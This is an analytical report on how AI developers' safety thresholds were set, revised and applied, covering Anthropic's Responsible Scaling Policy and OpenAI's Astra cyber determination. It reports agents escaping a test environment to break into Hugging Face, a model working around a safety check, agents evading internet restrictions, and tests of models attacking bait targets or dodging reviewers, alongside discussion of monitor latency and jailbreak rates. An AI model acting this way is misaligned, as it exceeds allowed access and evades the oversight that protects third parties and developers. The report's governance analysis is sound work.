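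Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the later stages in more detail. Specialists draft a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from the company's models and discusses whether they have crossed a threshold. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

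The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets unclear passages and handles reports that the company has broken it. To offset this concentration of authority in one person, Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member must be among the recipients of any complaint about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

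The board approves changes to the policy, so it matters who controls the board. After reading the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve the tests in advance. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often. The saturated tests described earlier show that this was a real problem, but advance approval was also one of the few things that stopped the company from choosing a test after seeing how the model did on it.

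### What a threshold costs and why companies accept one

Testing takes a lot of staff time, and large studies can take too long to be useful. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that its teams were rushing to finish each round instead of improving their methods. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and the company says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

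Safeguards cost more than tests. To meet its ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3), which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had to develop filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic describes the cost to the company as reasonable. Delay could cost the most, because a company that cannot meet its own standard has to hold back a model that customers would pay for.

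Companies benefit from adopting thresholds. Anthropic wanted its policy to act as a "forcing function": if a model can't launch without certain safeguards, the people building them no longer have to compete with every other project for attention. Competition for staff is another incentive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He reports that after a few recruits did so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

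Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible for practices that job candidates can easily identify, such as publishing a policy. It is less plausible for the level of a threshold, because few candidates will compare policies in that much detail.

Developers also find thresholds easier to accept when they are far from reaching them. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones largely undefined. Nobody could have worked out in 2023 how much it would cost to comply with the later levels, so the company's commercial staff had little to object to.

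### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

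Four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR listed only twelve published frameworks, so at least eight signatories had not published one. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for failing to do so.

The table breaks METR's counts down by company.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development | Full elicitation in tests | Timing of tests |
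|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

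Only the six companies in the first row covered both halves of the Seoul promise. NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but no capability threshold to trigger them. Cohere's framework mostly covered other matters, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination.

A clause marked "yes" in the table can also be weak. Meta's thresholds apply where its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matches what a rival already sells might never cross them. Microsoft uses qualitative levels for flexibility, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but go out of date quickly.

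The biological thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are very similar, as is G42's, which refers to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Imitation probably explains much of the similarity. It helped the idea spread quickly, but it also makes the companies' agreement weak evidence that they put the threshold in the right place.

### The first revisions of Anthropic's policy

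In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.
- The tests in one field had not been designed to show the required safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale.

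Anthropic judged that none of these had added much risk, which seems right. It responded to the weak elicitation by tracking the gaps, and to the other three by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about the placeholder tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Each change has a sensible explanation, and Anthropic behaved well in reporting a three-day delay. But it usually resolved differences between its practice and its policy by changing the policy.

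Version 2.0, released with this review, also downgraded a capability threshold to what this report calls an alert threshold. The first policy had required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need such strong safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. The same version added a threshold for AI research.

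Anthropic made two smaller updates in 2025. In March, it split the AI research threshold into two levels and added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it first applied ASL-3, it excluded more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. Anthropic said that terrorists were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That may well be true, but the company could have reached this conclusion a year earlier, when the change would not have looked like a way to make compliance easier.

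### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. A model crosses that one if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. One of these was its survey of 16 staff. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

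Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the version before it.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on rivals |
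| Security against states | Part of the company's own future standards | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds | One, at the higher of the two levels |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological only |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, with no formal threshold | Not mentioned |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

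The timing does not prove that Anthropic removed the lower AI research threshold to avoid crossing it. A complete rewrite of the policy takes longer than two weeks, and the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement. Even so, the ability to replace a junior researcher would no longer trigger any requirement by itself.

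Leaving out cyber operations also looked awkward after Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in April. Version 3.0 gives no reason for the omission. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

A Risk Report adds an assessment of the overall level of risk and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. It also covers some models that only staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its case on misalignment as numbered claims, so critics can challenge them one at a time. It also describes how the policy's thresholds had changed since the previous report.

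The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company compared its automated system with the bounties it had run since April. A goal this specific is better than a vague promise of strong safeguards, but Anthropic wrote the goal, did the comparison and announced the result itself.

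### The company's reasons

Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper set out the if-then form, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's main stated reason for the changes is the same collective action problem that motivates competitor clauses. If one company stops alone, the only effect may be that less careful companies take the lead.

Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the general commitment because it expected to face this choice later, at thresholds requiring safeguards it doubted it could provide alone. For example, RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

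Williams and Freund report a second reason: the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not declaring a threshold crossed. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a motive to read doubtful evidence in its own favour. This is a real problem, but it affects any threshold where the company that would face the consequences also decides whether the threshold has been crossed. A policy can solve it by making the consequences less severe or by having someone else decide, and the second option would have kept the commitment.

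Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold was often inconclusive. Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would be a clear public event that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it described a "zone of ambiguity", in which quick biology tests could no longer rule out the danger but did not establish it either. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about whether its own model was dangerous left it in a weak position to ask rivals to do the same.

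Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that kind of weakening much harder to notice, so Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change openly.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The old wording gives the critics a good case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Most readers would take that to mean Anthropic would stop if it lacked those safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

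However, Anthropic's policy had always included an exception. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended this to cases where a rival had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, while in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic told the public that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

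Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy in 2026, because the policy allowed the company to change it and the commitment had always been conditional. But the company abandoned what many people reasonably thought it had promised. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the company's reasons for the change, also say it failed to correct that impression.

Their own verdict is mixed. They reacted badly at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company attracts far more scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, for breaking a promise to pause than for publishing a report that admits to high risk. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

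They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception instead of pausing, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow. They would still have liked more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap or a board vote before the company deploys models above a certain level.

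This conclusion depends on Williams and Freund's belief that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Nine months later, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. They suggest that a commitment to pause was less unrealistic than Williams and Freund assumed, at least for releases, though the company is still developing new models. But because the policy did not require this pause, it does not determine when the pause should end.

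### Redefining the AI research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as version 3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and requires the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Others loosened scrutiny. Version 3.4 guarantees the full, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Anthropic said it made this change because some of the material is sensitive and the company has grown.

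The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify. In version 3.0, it covered models that could "significantly help" a well-supported team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must now be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, and that might be a much higher bar than "significantly help".

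The AI research threshold changed most. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress, and in April the company clarified that it meant the latter. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement (three times the computation and three times the efficiency), doubling the rate of progress would bring an 81-fold improvement in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less, because progress also depends on other things, such as chips.

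By July, the company had also changed the comparison. Progress must now be double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If progress on some index averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 but reached 14 in its fastest sustained period, the February wording would require 20 points a year and the July wording at least 28.

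Version 3.4 also excludes a case that had come up in the company's discussions. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its usual speed, and AI research tools bring it back to normal, the tools have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration and a steady rate is not a sign of one. But this exclusion would also let a company become almost completely dependent on automated research without triggering this part of the definition. The other part applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

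One change made the threshold easier to cross, because the company can now meet it merely by expecting the doubling. Anthropic used this provision on 10 November 2026, when it disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had just found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the latest definition took effect, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models at that time was low. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

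The determination leaves it unclear whether version 3.4's strictest duties apply yet. These duties, which include the promises to delay and the compulsory external review of heavily redacted reports, apply to individual models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. The company as a whole has crossed it, but Zinner notes that Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have done so in the system card dated a day before the amendment. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications. It updated its policy page on 2 December, with version 3.4 still in force.

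### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also came when its models were near a threshold. Two months earlier, the company had described pre-safeguard versions of its deep research tool as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

The original Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. Version 2 kept only the top two levels, and OpenAI may deploy a High-level model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules take safeguards into account, so in practice they might lead to the same decision. But the old rule set a limit for the remaining risk on a published scale, while the new one leaves that limit to the company's judgement. Version 2 also kept the biological threshold, which still focuses on people with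 only basic training. The competitor clause is the better-known change in Version 2.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Fortune reported that the company would deal with it through its terms of service and by monitoring the use of its models. Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Neither company derived its position from an estimate of expected harm, so it is hard to say which was right.

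Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The first version, in May 2024, had thresholds for autonomy, biological risks, cyber risks and machine-learning research. The second, in February 2025, recommended a security level for each. Version 3.0, that September, grouped the thresholds under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The company may have had less need to remove anything because its wording leaves so much open to interpretation. For example, a threshold that refers to expected harm "at severe scale" can stay in place while the company's view of what counts as severe changes.

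### Which thresholds lasted

The most durable threshold covers models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept it as their models approached it, and Anthropic's wording changed little between May 2025 and July 2026, except that it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards, which already existed and which it could afford, before it was certain that they were necessary.

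Anthropic weakened or removed other thresholds. It downgraded the self-replication threshold because it no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at that level. It removed the threshold for entry-level research when it was struggling to rule out that its models had the ability. It turned its commitment to resist theft by states into a recommendation before any model had triggered it, because it did not think it could meet the standard alone. It kept the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress but revised it heavily. The requirements that now apply regardless of what rivals do are mostly Anthropic's own research and monitoring goals, along with reporting on them.

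Being close to a threshold therefore doesn't explain the softening by itself, since the biological threshold was the closest. Two other factors seem to matter more: how demanding the required response is, and how clearly tests can show whether a model has crossed the threshold. These few cases, mostly from the company that publishes the fullest record of its changes, suggest that early work on practical safeguards does more than strict wording to keep a threshold from being weakened. Anthropic announced its plans for the ASL-3 filters in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, but it never clearly defined the standard for the level above ASL-3.

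## Applying a threshold to a real model

In May 2025, the biological threshold became the first to make Anthropic raise its safeguards for a model. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. Each company had a launch coming up and could no longer show that its model was below the threshold, though neither began with proof that its model was dangerous.

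### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Until then, every Anthropic model had run under ASL-2, the company's baseline. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protects the weights against opportunistic thieves. Security under ASL-3 has to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model that reached the threshold or that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it.

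The second condition put the burden of proof on Anthropic by making unclear evidence a reason to act. A developer that has to act only when a model reaches a threshold can keep waiting for clearer evidence, which in biology may never come.

Claude Opus 4's uplift in the virology trial was just under the level Anthropic treated as a warning sign, and the company announced that it did not know whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. It released the model with them and called this a precaution, but its policy left few alternatives besides holding the model back while it ran more tests. Anthropic's choice was sensible, because unnecessary safeguards would inconvenience some biologists, whereas missing ones could contribute to a mass killing.

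The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions under the policy. Their choice was easier because the safeguards already existed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

ASL-3 has one part for misuse and another for theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic runs filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Its main concern is the "universal" jailbreak, which gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Someone making a weapon needs many correct answers, and finding a new jailbreak for each would take far longer than reusing one.

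Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company guards against theft of the model's weights by limiting how much data can leave its systems. This works because the weights are large. If they filled one terabyte, for example, and the limit were 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them, giving the security team time to notice.

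Anthropic avoided a delayed launch by building the filters before any model needed them, but this took work, and running them is a continuing expense. The filters can also interfere with legitimate research, so Anthropic exempts some users. Each exemption weakens the protection, which then depends on how well those users are vetted.

Outsiders could read the reasons for the decision and a description of the safeguards, but they could not rerun the weapons tests. TIME published the news early, then temporarily took its article down. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the same day, stresses that the US had no binding rules for advanced AI. If Anthropic had decided that an uplift just below its warning sign was low enough, outsiders could not have overruled it.

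Weapons filters also affect few paying customers. A cyber threshold is more awkward for a developer because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, which is much of what the developer sells.

### The July incidents

OpenAI reached its cyber threshold just after a serious failure with other models. In July 2026, its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also attacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had been working together for months, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge.

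OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the agents also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. The agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A basic weakness of rules that depend on capability is that when a company bases its monitoring on its estimate of a model's ability, a low estimate removes the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

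There were smaller incidents too. On 29 July, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI that models in one of its tests had reached the internet, although they were supposed to have no access. OpenAI also paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after the model deliberately worked around a safety check. None of these cases began with a finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

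Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability. It announced this publicly the next day.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development once a model "reaches" the Critical threshold. Read strictly, this requirement did not yet apply on 7 August. OpenAI chose to treat unclear evidence as a reason to act, as Anthropic's policy had required for Opus 4.

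In response, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first.

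The announcement on 18 August went beyond Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all tests with tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

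Under the new system, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour could pass between detection and pause, and an agent can do a lot in that time. In November, OpenAI reported that a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which shortens the last step but still requires a person to give the order.

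These measures required extra computation for monitoring, and OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computation for investigating the Hugging Face incident alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

#### The evidence for the determination

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It had tested the model with the access that approved security specialists would get, rather than with the restrictions on ordinary users. This was the right choice because a threshold determination concerns what the model can do once someone has removed or bypassed those restrictions.

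The benchmark results were mixed evidence. Besides its suspect perfect score on ExploitBench, Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another test of attacks on software, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Neither score corresponds to a stated level at which a model becomes Critical. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench was more telling. In that test, OpenAI found that Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

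The expert tests on a hardened browser and operating system mattered most. The browser attack let Astra run commands on the computer, and the operating system attack raised its access from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and these demonstrations covered one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems were not "many". OpenAI did not, which counts in its favour. But the determination depended on a judgement about how far the results would generalise, and another company could have judged differently from the same evidence.

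The formal finding did not halt any work. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days earlier, after putting the new requirements in place. The framework's circular condition for resuming made it easy to restart before the finding. Because OpenAI had already specified its safeguards, it did not have to halt when it declared the threshold met. The earlier pauses came from the suspicion that Astra was Critical and from the July incidents.

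### The safeguards OpenAI accepted

OpenAI declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, declared the model's safeguards good enough for release. It considered two ways the model could cause severe harm. Criminals could use it for attacks, or the model could take unauthorised actions by itself, during development as well as after release.

OpenAI guarded against criminals by training Astra to refuse, adding filters, and looking for misuse within and across conversations. It also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past this layer fell almost fivefold.

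An attacker can try again, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers should catch some of them. Tracking accounts across conversations is especially useful because repeated attempts can then serve as a warning sign. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the remaining risk, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often an attacker would get past all the layers.

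To test for unauthorised actions, the company used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions.

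This is a large improvement over Sol, but a result of zero on staged temptations can't establish that Astra would behave well everywhere, because it might recognise that a target is bait. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that the system card also documents a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. That weakens one safeguard, since part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading it. The detectors that inspect the model's internal activity may make up for some of the loss.

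Based on later tests, OpenAI also believed that the safeguards in its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but these were not fully active in the research environment where the agents were running. OpenAI's conclusion is reassuring for customers, but it shows how little a release decision can reveal about the risk a model poses before release.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards met the framework's standard for release, which is undefined. An outsider could see that Astra was better protected than Sol, but not whether it was protected well enough for a model that was much better at attacking software.

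### Release with restricted functions

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

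The ordinary version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but does not write attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The threshold therefore determined which version each customer received but did not stop the release.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no connection to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review the blocked action and continue, but tasks in software that used the model through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. A company with many such customers will be under pressure to loosen its filters, and OpenAI said from the start that it planned to adjust them to reduce interruptions.

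The way the model is used also changed quickly. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities for unauthorised action than one that answers a question and stops. A determination of what the model can do still holds in the new setting, but the judgement that its safeguards are sufficient needs new evidence.

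### The dispute over the preparedness team

The advisory group that recommends a determination and the leaders who approve it rely on evidence that other people must produce. In August, there was a public dispute about who was producing that evidence at OpenAI.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. As of 18 August, the Financial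 Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. So they disagreed largely about whether the new arrangement still counted as a team.

This arrangement is defensible, since risk specialists who work beside engineers can see problems earlier, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But people who depend on a product team for their position may find it harder to tell that team to stop, and dividing the work by subject makes it less clear who is responsible for the whole assessment.

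The August slowdown shows that somebody at OpenAI could still interrupt work on a major model. As of mid-August, the company had not identified who made that decision. For each determination, a record of who recommended it, who approved it, and any disagreement would help outsiders more than the team's name.

### Pauses from thresholds and pauses from incidents

The pauses overlapped, and OpenAI's explanations for them differed. On 18 August, it attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence on Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks "after" that incident to harden its systems. The table separates the pauses by trigger as far as those accounts allow.

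| When in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Internal use of a new model for long tasks | Incidents | A rebuilt safety system |
| Right after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research systems that could run code or use tools with internet access | Incident | Separate review of each project |
| Two weeks in July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Mainly the incident | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
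| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | Written threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out | Meeting those controls |
| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement learning run | Both | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Incident | A verified fix and further attack tests |

Only the pause of 7 August clearly came from the written threshold, and it was one of the narrower pauses. This is partly because the incident had already led OpenAI to stop some of the work that the threshold might otherwise have stopped. But incidents also led to pauses of work unrelated to Astra.

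The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models. The company said its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes it as the company's second development pause in three months.

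OpenAI could act quickly in September because the incident had disproved a specific assumption. Nobody had to decide whether the model's ability was "critical" or how many systems counted as "many". The condition for resuming was also clearer than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for others, though it still judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

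But an incident is a poor substitute for a threshold, because something has to go wrong first. The agent in September reached a chatbot. In July, other companies suffered a break-in before OpenAI stopped anything. A written commitment can include both a capability threshold for dangers that testers can foresee and a rule for pausing whenever events disprove part of the safety case.

### What became of the rewrite

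In August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect what future models could do. Much of the text dated from December 2023, despite the revision in 2025. When OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI had not published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework it published in May is a separate document. On 18 November, the company published an account of its safeguards that described stricter practices, including a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, but this did not replace the framework either. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot that gives four outside organisations a secure place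 to work inside the company, which should let them see more than the public could in August.

Much of what a new framework might contain therefore already exists in announcements and guidelines from August to November. Anyone who wants to know what OpenAI requires for a Critical model has to piece it together from these documents, and OpenAI says the safety-case guidelines are early and that it expects them to change. The definition of Critical and the circular condition for resuming still date from April 2025, and they will apply to the next model that reaches the threshold unless OpenAI replaces them first.

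## Putting thresholds into law

OpenAI can replace its definition of Critical because the definition is its own. A legislature can take that freedom away by writing a threshold into statute, by requiring companies to set thresholds and follow them, or by leaving the details to a regulator or an expert code, where they can be revised later. Most laws on advanced AI combine these approaches. They specify which developers they cover but leave the capability thresholds to someone else.

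### Who should set the threshold

A company can't change a threshold set in statute, but nobody else can correct it quickly either. New York nearly enacted such a threshold in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended act has no such ban and takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the first vote. At the pace AISI had measured, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become roughly fourteen times longer in that time. If the legislature had chosen a cyber test that only the best models could attempt in 2025, most new models would probably pass it by the time the law applied.

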